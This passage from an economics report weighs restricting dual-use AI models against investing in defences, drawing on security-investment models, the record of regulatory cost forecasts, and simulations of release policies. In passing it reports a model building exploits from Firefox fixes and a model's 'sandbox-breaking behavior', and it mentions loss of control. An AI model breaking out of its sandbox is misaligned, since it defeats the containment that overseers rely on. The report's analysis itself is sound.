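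The experts' scenario also assumed safeguards that work, including limits on the spread of open-weight models. If open models reach the same level some months later, as they have in cybersecurity, the safeguards could then lose much of their effect while screening continued to work. The experts also gave their estimates before Hong and colleagues reported that novices gained little from models of that period. The experts may therefore have overestimated how much a model that scored well on a written test would help at a laboratory bench. Since such forecasts can't be tested against the historical record, these numbers are best read as a summary of informed opinion.

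### What a repair prevents

Publishing a security fix can increase the risk of attack until the fix reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the AI model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model used them to work out attacks on six recent versions of the browser, and one attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Delivering a finished fix sooner may therefore prevent more harm than writing another one.

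The harm a repair prevents also depends on how many attacks it blocks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses a defender who keeps testing an AI system and fixing the problems found. Suppose the system is open to 100 attacks in ten families, and each round of testing finds one of the 100 at random, whether or not it has been fixed. Covering all 100 takes about 519 rounds on average if each repair blocks only the attack that testers found, but about 29 if each repair blocks the whole family. Two teams that make the same number of repairs a month can therefore prevent very different amounts of harm. The calculation assumes that later updates never undo an earlier repair, which real software does not guarantee.

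### The Gordon–Loeb model

Security economists have long studied how much a firm should spend when each dollar prevents less harm than the one before. The standard model comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let v be the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing extra, L the loss if one happens and z the firm's spending. The function S(z, v) gives the chance of a breach after that spending. The firm chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

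[v − S(z, v)] · L − z

The bracketed term is the reduction in the chance of a breach. As in the planner's problem, the last dollar spent should prevent one dollar of loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for the two families of functions they examined, the best level of spending z is at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL.

The bound is easy to derive when spending reduces risk exponentially, so that S = v·e^(−kz) for some constant k. The best spending is then z = ln(kvL)/k, provided kvL is above 1. As a share of vL, this is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL. That share reaches its maximum of 1/e when x = e.

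A firm with a 40% chance of a $10 million breach has an expected loss of $4 million. If each $1 million of spending halves the risk, the first million prevents $2 million of loss, the second prevents $1 million and the third prevents $500,000. The best amount to spend is $1.47 million, about 37% of the expected loss. If each million cut the risk by 90%, the best amount would be $960,000. If each million cut it by 10%, the firm should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss.

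The firm's expected loss excludes harm to others. Suppliers and other businesses bore nearly half of the loss from the Jaguar Land Rover attack. If the total loss is twice the firm's own, a planner would want this firm to spend $2.47 million, because doubling the loss justifies halving the risk once more. A rule that limits spending to 37% of a firm's own losses can therefore leave society with too little defence.

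The 37% figure also depends on the shape of S, which nobody observes directly. Willemson (2006) constructed a function that meets Gordon and Loeb's conditions but for which the best amount to spend is up to 50% of the expected loss, and showed that slightly looser conditions allow almost 100%. For example, if S fell in a straight line to zero at $3.9 million, every dollar up to that point would remove the same amount of risk and prevent slightly more than a dollar of loss, so the firm should spend the whole $3.9 million, or 98% of its expected loss.

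Other functions give a lower ceiling. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, assumes that the chance of a breach is α/(α + d), where α is how widely a firm deploys AI and d is its security spending. If α is fixed, the best d never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. Choi also lets the firm's initial vulnerability grow with deployment, whereas Gordon and Loeb take it as given. When a more capable AI also needs wider access to the firm's systems, a breach does more damage, and the firm may respond by deploying less AI and spending more on security.

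### Defence up to the point of deterrence

Gordon and Loeb's attacker does not react to the firm's defences. In the second part of Majumdar and Chavan's paper the attacker does, and stops attacking once it no longer pays. The defender chooses m, the rate at which it discovers flaws, and μ, the rate at which it ends a successful attack (a different μ from Commey's). The attacker then decides how much effort to put into finding a flaw first. Attack stops paying when

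m · μ ≥ v · r / c

where v is now what the attacker gains for each unit of time inside the system, r is how quickly effort turns up a flaw and c is the cost of that effort. Defence beyond this threshold prevents nothing more, since nobody is attacking. Below it, the chance of a successful attack is 1 − √(mμ/θ), with θ standing for the right-hand side.

In their illustrative example, m and μ both start at 1, θ is 4, and a successful attack costs the defender 8 for each unit of time it lasts. If we read the costs as millions of dollars, the expected loss is $4 million, the same as for the firm above. In the table, μ stays at 1 and both firms can buy protection in units of $1 million.

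| Units bought | Expected loss if each unit halves the risk | Expected loss if each unit raises m by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.00 million | $4.00 million |
| 1 | $2.00 million | $2.34 million |
| 2 | $1.00 million | $1.07 million |
| 3 | $0.50 million | $0 |
| 4 | $0.25 million | $0 |

The two columns are similar for the first two units, so it might be impossible to tell from past losses which model is right, but the models lead to different decisions. The first firm should stop spending at $1.47 million. The second should also buy a third unit, which prevents $1.07 million of loss, and then stop. Its total spending is $3 million, or 75% of its expected loss, about twice the Gordon–Loeb ceiling.

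Deterrence is not always worth its price. At $1.5 million a unit, the second firm should buy about three-quarters of a unit and accept some attacks, and at $2 million or more it should buy nothing. Faster repair is sometimes a better buy than more testing. In some cases, faster repair ends attacks sooner without making them less likely to succeed.

AI can move the threshold by making attacks cheaper. If the attacker's cost halves, θ doubles from 4 to 8, and the expected loss at the firm that had bought three units rises from zero to $2.34 million, even though its defences are the same. A restriction that raises the attacker's cost by a third lowers θ from 4 to 3. This saves $0.62 million at a firm with no extra defence, $1.07 million at a firm with two units and nothing at a firm with three, where attacks had already stopped. Restriction is therefore most valuable here to firms whose defences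 are just short of deterring attacks, whereas in the planner's example at the start of this report, each increase in defence made restriction less useful.

Majumdar and Chavan chose these parameters for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks. Their model also has only one defender. An attacker who gives up on a well-defended bank may attack a hospital instead. The bank then avoids its whole loss, but society avoids only the difference between the bank's loss and the hospital's.

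## How accurate have advance cost estimates been in other fields?

AI restrictions are too new for anyone to have compared many forecasts of their costs with their actual costs. Rules on pollution and workplace safety are older, and US agencies have to estimate the cost of each major rule in advance, so researchers can check how accurate those estimates were.

### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

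*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecast and actual costs for 28 rules, most of them from the EPA or the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of only three. An estimate counted as accurate if the actual cost fell within 25% of it or within the agency's own margin of error. The comparison covers direct costs, such as equipment and running expenses, and leaves out forecasts by industry, which has a reason to exaggerate.

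The working paper behind the study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), covers 25 rules in more detail. It distinguishes between the amount of pollution or other harm that a rule removed and the cost of removing each unit.

| Agency's forecast of | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
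| Cost per unit removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Among the EPA and OSHA rules alone, the forecast of unit cost was too high for six rules and too low for six. Total costs were often lower than forecast because the rules achieved less than the agencies expected. When OSHA limited emissions from coke ovens, for example, each unit of reduction cost more than forecast, but firms spent far less in total than forecast, largely because many did not fully comply.

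Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in all. If only 50 comply and each spends $300,000, the total is $15 million. The agency has overestimated the total cost by a third and underestimated the cost per plant by a third, and the public gets half the expected protection.

When unit costs were lower than estimated, it was usually because firms found a cheaper way to comply. Before the US government limited residues of the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, one estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but they changed their methods and destroyed three. Agencies overestimated costs most consistently for rules that used fees or tradable permits, which let firms choose how to comply. They overestimated the costs of seven of the eight such rules in the working paper.

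The way agencies correct their cost estimates may also bias them upwards. A firm facing a costly rule will complain if the forecast is too low, but hardly anyone has a reason to point out when it is too high.

### Too high on average, or just inaccurate?

Later reviews found a weaker tendency to overestimate costs. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) describes a 2005 White House budget office review in which 16 of 40 forecasts were too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. Some of the review's cases came from Harrington and colleagues, so it was not a fully independent check. In the Netherlands, the combined cost forecast for eight environmental rules was only 13% above the actual total.

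Simpson also argues that forecasts can be too high most of the time without being biased. Suppose a rule has a 90% chance of costing $80 million and a 10% chance of costing $280 million. The average is $100 million, so an agency that forecasts that amount is unbiased, even though its forecast will be too high nine times out of ten.

Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is misleading for a similar reason. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, the unbiased forecast is again $100 million. The ratio is then either 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the agency overestimates costs by a third.

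Simpson tested for bias by fitting a straight line to the forecast and actual costs of 18 rules. Unbiased forecasts should give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The fitted values were 0.95 and −0.09, close enough for chance to explain the difference. The journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), cautions that finding no bias in so little data is weak evidence that there is none. Individual errors were large, with forecasts ranging from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much.

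Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2021) but could not tell whether the agency's cost forecasts were generally too high or too low. They could judge the forecast of total cost for only three rules. Two of those forecasts were probably too high, and one was about right. For 10 of the 13 rules, firms complied in ways the EPA had not expected. The EPA thought railways would meet one standard by rebuilding most of their existing long-distance locomotives, but they rebuilt only 6% of them. For another rule, the agency counted on cheap ethanol from grasses and farm waste, but producers never made as much as expected, so the rule probably cost more than forecast.

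### Ranking measures from cheapest to dearest

Climate planners often summarise their options in a marginal abatement cost curve. The National Research Council's *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011) explains that analysts build one by estimating how many tonnes of emissions each measure would save and the cost per tonne, then ranking the measures from cheapest to most expensive. A planner can then select measures in that order until the total savings meet a target. Analysts could build the same kind of curve for AI by ranking filters, patches and screening by their cost per unit of harm prevented.

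In *Marginal abatement cost curves*, Kesicki and Ekins (2012) urge caution with these curves. Among other faults, a curve that assesses each measure separately ignores how measures affect one another, so it may count the same saving twice.

In an invented example, heating a building produces 100 tonnes of emissions a year and its appliances produce 40. Insulation would halve the need for heat, a heat pump would cut emissions from the remaining heating by 60%, and better appliances would save 20 tonnes.

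| Measure | Annual cost | Saving on its own | Cost per tonne on its own | Saving after insulation | Cost per tonne after insulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation | $2,000 | 50 tonnes | $40 | – | – |
| Heat pump | $3,000 | 60 tonnes | $50 | 30 tonnes | $100 |
| Appliances | $1,200 | 20 tonnes | $60 | 20 tonnes | $60 |

The standard curve ranks the heat pump second, but once the building has insulation, the heat pump saves less and drops to third. A planner who needs to save 70 tonnes of emissions and follows the standard ranking buys insulation and the heat pump for $5,000, when insulation and appliances would have been enough at $3,200. The standard curve also shows insulation and the heat pump saving 110 tonnes of heating emissions, which is more than the heating produces.

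Filters and DNA screening overlap in the same way, but other measures make each other more effective. For example, finding more flaws does little for a maintainer with a long backlog until the project hires people to fix them.

Curves built from separate estimates also tend to leave out costs that don't appear on an invoice, such as the trouble of choosing a new technology and learning to use it. Jayant Sathaye, a speaker at the National Research Council's workshop, said that only about 45% of the energy savings shown by such curves would remain after accounting for everything that hinders adoption. Another speaker, Mark Jaccard, objected that the curves are drawn as if the last fifth of users cost no more to reach than the first. For software patches, the last fifth of users would include the hospitals with old scanners.

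A single line also doesn't show how uncertain the ranking is. Harrington and colleagues would still call an estimate accurate if it were off by 25%. With errors that large, insulation in the example might cost $50 per tonne and the heat pump $37.50, which would reverse their order.

Picking the measures with the lowest estimates also leads planners to underestimate costs, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose two measures each truly cost $100, and each estimate is equally likely to be $80 or $120. There is a three-in-four chance that at least one estimate is $80, so a planner who picks the lower one expects to pay $90 on average but pays $100. The 1999 working paper describes this effect in government projects, where it is one reason for cost overruns.

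Finally, these curves show costs at one moment. Grubb (2024) points out that early investment lowers later unit costs, so a measure that looks expensive today may be worth starting because that will make it cheaper in ten years. Klepper and Peterson found that a country's curve also shifts with how much the rest of the world cuts emissions, because those cuts change energy prices. The cost of restricting one AI model probably depends on other developers in a similar way. If only one company blocks a type of request, its users can go elsewhere, but if every company blocks it, they lose the capability.

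### What would encryption controls cost?

The 1990s debate over encryption may be the closest precedent for forecasting the cost of restricting AI. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government treated strong encryption as a dual-use technology and restricted its export, and American companies warned that they would lose foreign customers.

One forecast came from the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies that included IBM and AT&T. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996), a newspaper brief posted to a mailing list, reports the group's estimate that American companies would lose up to $60 billion, or 30% of an expected $200 billion in computer sales. *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998) reports the institute's estimate, made two years later, of up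 to $96 billion over five years, or $140 billion if the government also required companies to deposit copies of their encryption keys. Without the deposit requirement, that is at most about $19 billion a year, less than a third of the earlier figure if the $60 billion was for a single year.

The $60 billion figure rests on the assumption that a customer who can't get strong encryption will buy the whole computer from someone else. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* described the same sum as a possible loss to encryption manufacturers. That makes little sense, because the entire US encryption market was worth between $500 million and $1 billion in 1996, according to Bellovin's *CBO estimates* (1997).

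Lost sales also overstate what a country loses, because the workers and factories behind a lost export can make something else, though less profitably (Elwell 2000, *Export Controls*). Elwell used studies of other trade restrictions to estimate the loss to the economy at 5% to 35% of the lost sales, which would be $3 billion to $21 billion of the $60 billion. The $60 billion itself looks high for encryption alone, since a 1995 study cited by Elwell put lost sales from all US export controls at $10 billion to $40 billion.

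Nobody can check the forecasts directly, because the government relaxed the controls. It announced the change in September 1999 and issued the new rules in January 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. Sales after that date therefore do not show what losses the old controls would have caused. The forecasts may also have helped to prevent the losses they predicted, if they helped to persuade the government to relax the controls.

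### Applying the record to AI

The record of older regulation is most useful for estimating similar costs, such as what a DNA company spends to comply with a screening rule. Those costs may well fall faster than forecasters expect. In an experiment, AI made customer checks much cheaper. But low spending can also mean that companies are screening badly, as the coke-oven rule suggests.

Governments may instead underestimate the cost of defences they build themselves. Harrington and colleagues note that public works usually cost more than planned, and cite a study in which officials in eight American cities underestimated the cost of building railways and overestimated how many people would ride them. A national network for testing sewage is more like those railways than like a pollution rule, so a planner who assumed that all cost estimates are too high would probably underestimate its cost.

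The largest cost of restriction is probably the foregone benefit, and the regulatory record offers little evidence on how accurately that can be estimated. Agencies seldom estimated how much research or innovation a rule would prevent, so there are few estimates to check. The study of select-agent research looked for such a loss but could not separate the effect of the rules from that of new funding. If anything, leaving out this kind of cost makes estimates too low. Harrington and colleagues cite models of the whole economy in which the long-run social cost of regulation is 30% to 50% higher than direct spending on compliance.

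Innovation may also affect AI restrictions differently from pollution controls. A cheaper scrubber lowers the cost of cutting pollution without making the pollution more valuable. A better AI model may let a filter make fewer mistakes, but it also makes each mistake more expensive. In the invented biology example, a filter that refused 2% of legitimate queries cost users $100,000 a month. If a new version refuses only 1% but each answer is worth three times as much, the monthly loss rises to $150,000.

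Encryption became more useful as business moved online. According to a NIST analysis described by the Niskanen Center (2015), the costs of an early encryption standard fell and its benefits rose between 1973 and 1982. A forecast of encryption's value based on its value in 1973 would soon have been too low, and AI models are improving much faster than encryption did then.

Attackers also innovate, unlike pollutants. A filter may become cheaper to run every year while the cost per attack prevented rises, because more attackers have learned to get round it. Fraas and colleagues recommend deciding at the time a rule is adopted what to measure, since the data are hard to recover later. For an AI restriction, that would mean measuring how long legitimate tasks take and how many attacks succeed, both before and after the restriction begins.

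## How sensitive are policy conclusions to the estimates?

An error in a cost estimate does harm only if it leads to a worse policy. In the planner's example, a and b set how steeply the marginal costs of restriction and defence rise, and harm is 100 with no measures in place. Suppose b is 100. For any level of restriction r, the best level of defence is then d = 1 − r, and the total cost comes to

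50 + (a/2 − 50)·r²

As a rises past 100, the best policy jumps from full restriction with no defence to full defence with no restriction. This happens because the bracket is negative when a is below 100, so each further step of restriction lowers the total, and positive when a is above 100, so each step raises it.

Regret is the extra cost of the policy chosen on a wrong estimate, compared with the best policy in hindsight.

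| Estimate of a | True a | Policy chosen | Its cost | Lowest possible cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 101 | Full restriction | 50.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 120 | Full restriction | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 80 | 200 | Full restriction | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 80 | Full defence | 50 | 40 | 10 |

In the first row the planner chooses the wrong policy, but this adds almost nothing to the total cost because the two policies cost about the same when a is near 100. In the second row the estimate is 25% too low, which raises the total cost by a fifth, even though Harrington and colleagues would have counted such an estimate as accurate in their review of past regulation. In the third row the total cost doubles. Overestimating a is less dangerous here because full defence costs 50 whatever the value of a.

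There is no jump when b is 200. Doubling a from 200 to 400 lowers the best r from 0.33 to 0.14, and a planner who misses the change incurs a cost of 77.8 instead of 71.4, a regret of 6.3. So the size of a policy change is a poor guide to the cost of getting it wrong.

A planner who is unsure of a might restrict partially to limit regret. When b is 100, partial restriction is never cheaper than both full restriction and full defence. But if a is either 80 or 200, setting r at 0.41 and d at 0.59 keeps regret to 8.3 in both cases, whereas regret can reach 10 under full defence and 50 under full restriction. If the two values of a are equally likely, this partial policy costs 53.3 on average, compared with 50 for full defence.

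### Four policies and 2,048 sets of assumptions

Commey ran a larger test of this kind on four ways to release a dual-use model:

- controlled access, through the developer's servers or a gate;
- a defender-first window, followed by public release of the weights with safeguards;
- immediate release of the weights with default safeguards;
- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions.

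Commey's model scores each policy by its benefits minus its harms. At the baseline settings, which are all assumptions, a 1.72-year window before release scores highest, at −1.067, followed by immediate release with safeguards (−1.112), permanent controlled access (−1.459) and minimally restricted release (−1.955). The regret, or score lost by not choosing the best policy, is only 0.045 for immediate release with safeguards but 0.392 for permanent controlled access. The best window is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so its length is not a recommendation.

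Commey then varied 13 inputs. Two are how fast skilled attackers and scattered defenders find substitutes. Four more are the harm done by casual misusers, the protection each additional defender contributes, how much more the model helps attackers than defenders, and how quickly selected defenders deploy protection. Another two are how much default safeguards deter misuse and how much they hinder legitimate work. Three are one-time losses from releasing weights that nobody can recall, from releasing them with fewer restrictions, and from a failure of the controlled system. The last two are the cost of delay and the benefits from release. Commey ran the simulation at 2,048 points spread evenly through the ranges of these inputs, recorded the best policy at each, and repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges.

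| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Reference ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 91.8% together with the window | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | (see above) | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Controlled access wins more than four times as often with wide ranges as with narrow ones, even though only the assumed ranges differ. How often it wins also depends heavily on particular inputs. The next table compares the points in the lowest and highest quarters of each input's reference range.

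| Input | Controlled access wins, lowest quarter | Controlled access wins, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from casual misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of release | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Loss if the controlled system fails | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Attackers' speed in finding substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Extra loss from minimally restricted release | 19.1% | 17.7% |

The 18.3% is the share of tested points at which controlled access wins, and that share depends on where the analyst places the points. In the planner's example with b at 100, full restriction wins whenever a is below 100. If an analyst spreads values of a evenly from 80 to 200, restriction wins at 17% of them, compared with 50% for a range of 50 to 150 and 25% for a range of 0 to 400. Treating such a share as the probability that a policy is right would require evidence that each value in the range is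 equally likely, but Commey chose the ranges to illustrate competing arguments and did not fit them to data.

A policy's share of wins also counts narrow wins the same as large ones. The best policy beats the next by less than 0.01 at 6.9% of the reference points. Most of these near ties involve the defender-first window, which won at 642 points, 118 of them by less than 0.01. In one region of the model, the best window lasts either a few days or nearly two years, and both barely beat immediate release with safeguards. A small change in an input there could lengthen the recommended window a hundredfold but barely change welfare. The choice of policy usually matters more than it does in these near ties, since the median gap between the best policy and the runner-up is 0.227, about a quarter of the gap between the best and worst policies at the baseline.

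Some assumptions never vary, including the discount rate of 0.35 a year. Before counting harm, the baseline advantage of safeguarded release over controlled access is 0.26 a year, which is worth 0.74 in total at that rate but would be worth 5.2 at a rate of 0.05. The one-time loss from an irreversible release is 0.38 at either rate, so a planner who cared more about the distant future would give it less weight relative to yearly benefits and yearly misuse.

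The simulation also fixes the share of defenders each policy reaches at 0.18 under controlled access, 0.48 during the window and 1 after open release. Anthropic's decision to admit verified individuals in October 2026 probably raised the real figure for controlled access, but these results can't show how much that improves its ranking. Commey considers another fixed assumption the most consequential. The simulation scales the benefits of release up or down together, so open weights always bring more benefit than a window, and a window more than controlled access. None of the 2,048 points tests a different ordering.

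### Developers who gate their strongest models

In the planner's example, the best policy uses only the cheaper measure whenever a times b is below 10,000, so people who disagree about policy are disagreeing about which measure costs less. Real disputes are also about how long a restriction works and who gets access in the meantime.

Developers who restrict access to their models have to assume that they can tell most defenders from most attackers, that the attackers they exclude can't quickly get the same help elsewhere, and that the defenders they admit will use the time well. Their best argument is that, with vetting, restrictions place little burden on the people who matter. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models block most cyber work. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports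 a test of 50 tasks in which filters stopped an ordinary customer of Claude Opus 5.5 at the first prompt every time. The filters blocked 46 tasks for a team with Defense Access and none for a team with Red Team Access. The team with Red Team Access completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. For an approved red team, most of the remaining burden is applying and waiting for approval.

The cost to everyone else is falling too. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early tests Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. An older model answers the requests that Fable blocks, so the user loses only the difference in quality, unless the older model refuses as well.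 If *a* was 200 in the planner's example and every block cost the same, 55% fewer blocks would reduce *a* to 90, and the best policy would switch from no restriction to full restriction. A planner still using the old estimate would have a regret of 5.

A count of blocked requests leaves out some of the costs of gating. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how selective access lets AI companies influence which defenders get the best tools, and therefore which security firms can compete. Controlled access also protects the developer's subscription revenue, and Commey points out that a developer may therefore restrict more than is good for society, even if the restriction does not improve security.

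Evidence that defenders who are given access don't use it to improve protection would weaken this position most. So far the evidence is mixed. By Anthropic's count, partners in Project Glasswing verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July 2026, and the company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

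### Advocates of open weights

The best case for open weights starts from an attacker who already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model then takes nothing from that attacker, but it may still take something from defenders. For this situation Commey gives a simple test. Release with safeguards is better than control if

(Δb + Δh − Δm) / ρ > ΔI

where Δb is the extra yearly benefit to ordinary users, Δh is the harm that newly equipped defenders prevent each year, Δm is the extra casual misuse, ρ is the discount rate and ΔI is the one-time loss from a release that nobody can undo.

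Suppose release would bring $20 million a year in ordinary benefits and $30 million in better defence, and cause $40 million in casual misuse. The net gain of $10 million a year is worth about $29 million at a discount rate of 0.35, or $200 million at 0.05, and release is right if the one-time loss is smaller than that. But if casual misuse comes to $55 million, release loses $5 million a year and is wrong at any discount rate. The case for open weights therefore depends on casual misuse being modest and on many scattered defenders adding real protection. In the simulation, safeguarded release wins at 26.8% of points when the protection added by each extra defender is in the lowest quarter of its range, and at 60.4% when it is in the highest quarter.

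Meta's case for its Llama models, as Commey summarises it, includes other benefits: firms can customise a model, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta estimated that running its largest Llama 3.1 model costs about half as much as running GPT-4o, and admitted that wide adoption would also help Meta. Hugging Face's investigators had a further reason to want a model they could run themselves, because hosted models refused their requests during an incident.

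These benefits depend on people being able to run the model. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised chips, so a small hospital can download the weights but can't run them on its own equipment, while a well-funded attacker may be able to. In one of Commey's tests, both sides receive the weights on the same day but take different amounts of time to start using them. Immediate release is better than a defender-first window only if defenders are ready sooner than skilled attackers. The case for open weights would be weaker if attacks by unskilled people clearly rose after a strong open release, or if evidence showed that few defenders outside large companies ever deploy such models.

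### Resilience first

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that society should put most of its effort into downstream defence, which they call resilience. They compare restricting AI with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck. If open models are only months behind the best closed ones, restrictions have to expand each year to keep working, first to open weights, then to access through developers' servers, and then perhaps to publishing research. In this argument, the restriction curve is steep and gets steeper over time.

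For the defence curve, they point to fuzzers, programs that feed software strange inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, but they became mainly a tool for defenders, who also have better access to the systems being tested. Screening DNA orders is similarly attractive because it works whether or not the attacker used AI.

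The position therefore depends on defence being affordable and arriving in time, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the difficulty. They recall that teenagers once took down leading websites before defences improved. They also blame weak government for the lack of investment so far, since resilience needs many agencies and organisations to act, while a restriction may need only one order from the executive. They claim that resilience is far less burdensome than strict control, but do not estimate the cost of either. They add that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but a planner still has to count the costs to hospitals and volunteer maintainers.

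Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If open models stopped catching up and a restriction could last for years, that expectation would be wrong, and restriction would be worth much more. The case for resilience would also be weaker if governments paid for patching at schools and hospitals and the time to install a patch hardly fell, because the defence curve would then be as steep as the one for restriction.

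The three positions overlap more than their slogans suggest. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that limiting access may help for a short time and is fairly favorable to testing before release. In May 2026 Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely, and it has since released Fable, which combines a Mythos model with stricter filters. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how many months a restriction lasts and how much defenders accomplish in that time.

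### When the loss can't be undone

Some people think the possibility of catastrophic harm makes estimates like these irrelevant. In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defends restraint in developing AI that humans might lose control of. He argues that if there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by holding back, a plan that never holds back would result in extinction in those cases, and no later benefit could make up for that. Loss of control is a different danger from misuse, but the same reasoning applies to both.

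Changing the planner's example shows how very large harm affects the choice. In the changed version, b is still 100, but even full restriction lets through 1% of the harm and full defence lets through 5%.

| Harm with no measures | a | Full restriction alone | Full defence alone | Both in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 41 | 55 | 90 |
| 100 | 200 | 101 | 55 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 140 | 550 | 95 |
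| 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 550 | 155 |

At ordinary levels of harm, which of the three options is cheapest depends on a, the parameter for the cost of restriction. When the harm is a hundred times larger, using both measures in full is cheapest whether a is 80 or 200. A planner facing a possible catastrophe can therefore use a much rougher estimate of what restriction costs.

The argument has no natural stopping point. If the harm were 1 million, both measures together would still leave 500, and the planner should pay up to 500 for anything that removed the rest. With a large enough harm, any restriction passes the test. Kapoor and Narayanan ask those who favour extraordinary measures where they would stop, and whether they would ban open weights, require approval for every model, or stop researchers from moving abroad. Without an answer, Kapoor and Narayanan expect the demands to grow as AI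 improves.

Putting a probability on a catastrophe limits how much spending its prevention can justify. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a restriction that costs $20 billion a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the annual chance by at least 0.2 percentage points. The experts who forecast epidemics thought that AI could raise the annual chance of a very deadly one by 1.2 points, so a cut of 0.2 points is conceivable. If the whole risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.01%, no restriction could lower it by that much. The planner must also count any risk that the restriction adds. If it adds 0.1 points by slowing work on vaccines, it must remove 0.3 points to justify its cost.

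The choice of policy can depend on one such estimate. In a simple model of two countries racing to build superintelligent AI, Carlsmith puts the risk of extinction at 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does and 10% if both hold back. Suppose your country would be sure to win if it raced, and let q be the chance that the rival holds back when you do. Holding back then carries a risk of 10q + 60(1 − q) per cent, which is below 50% only if q is above 0.2. If q is 0.1, holding back raises the risk from 50% to 55%. Extinction is at stake whatever the value of q, so the size of the stakes can't settle which policy is safer.

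Carlsmith accepts that restraint can do net harm even while serious danger remains, for example by concentrating power or giving ground to authoritarian governments. He makes a stronger case for "building the brakes", or developing the ability to slow down if the evidence gets worse, which sacrifices less than slowing down now. Released model weights cannot be recalled, which is a reason to delay release if better evidence is coming soon. But delay can also cause permanent losses, for example if patient records are stolen from a hospital that lacked a good defensive tool.

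According to a critic's summary (oliviahelens, *AI is Not Normal Technology*), Kapoor and Narayanan warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, so they want policymakers to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself.

### What is it worth to know more?

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss from using a signal optimally. In the planner's example with b at 100, suppose a is equally likely to be 80 or 200. Full restriction would then cost 40 or 100, an average of 70, so a planner who can't find out a chooses full defence at 50. A planner who knows a chooses restriction at 40 half the time and defence at 50 the other half, for an average of 45, so the information is worth 5.

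| Equally likely values of a | Lowest expected cost without knowing | Expected cost if the planner knows | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 or 101 | 50 | 49.75 | 0.25 |
| 80 or 200 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 40 or 160 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 150 or 400 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Reducing uncertainty is valuable only if it might change the decision. The last row has the widest range, but narrowing it would be the least valuable because the planner would choose full defence either way.

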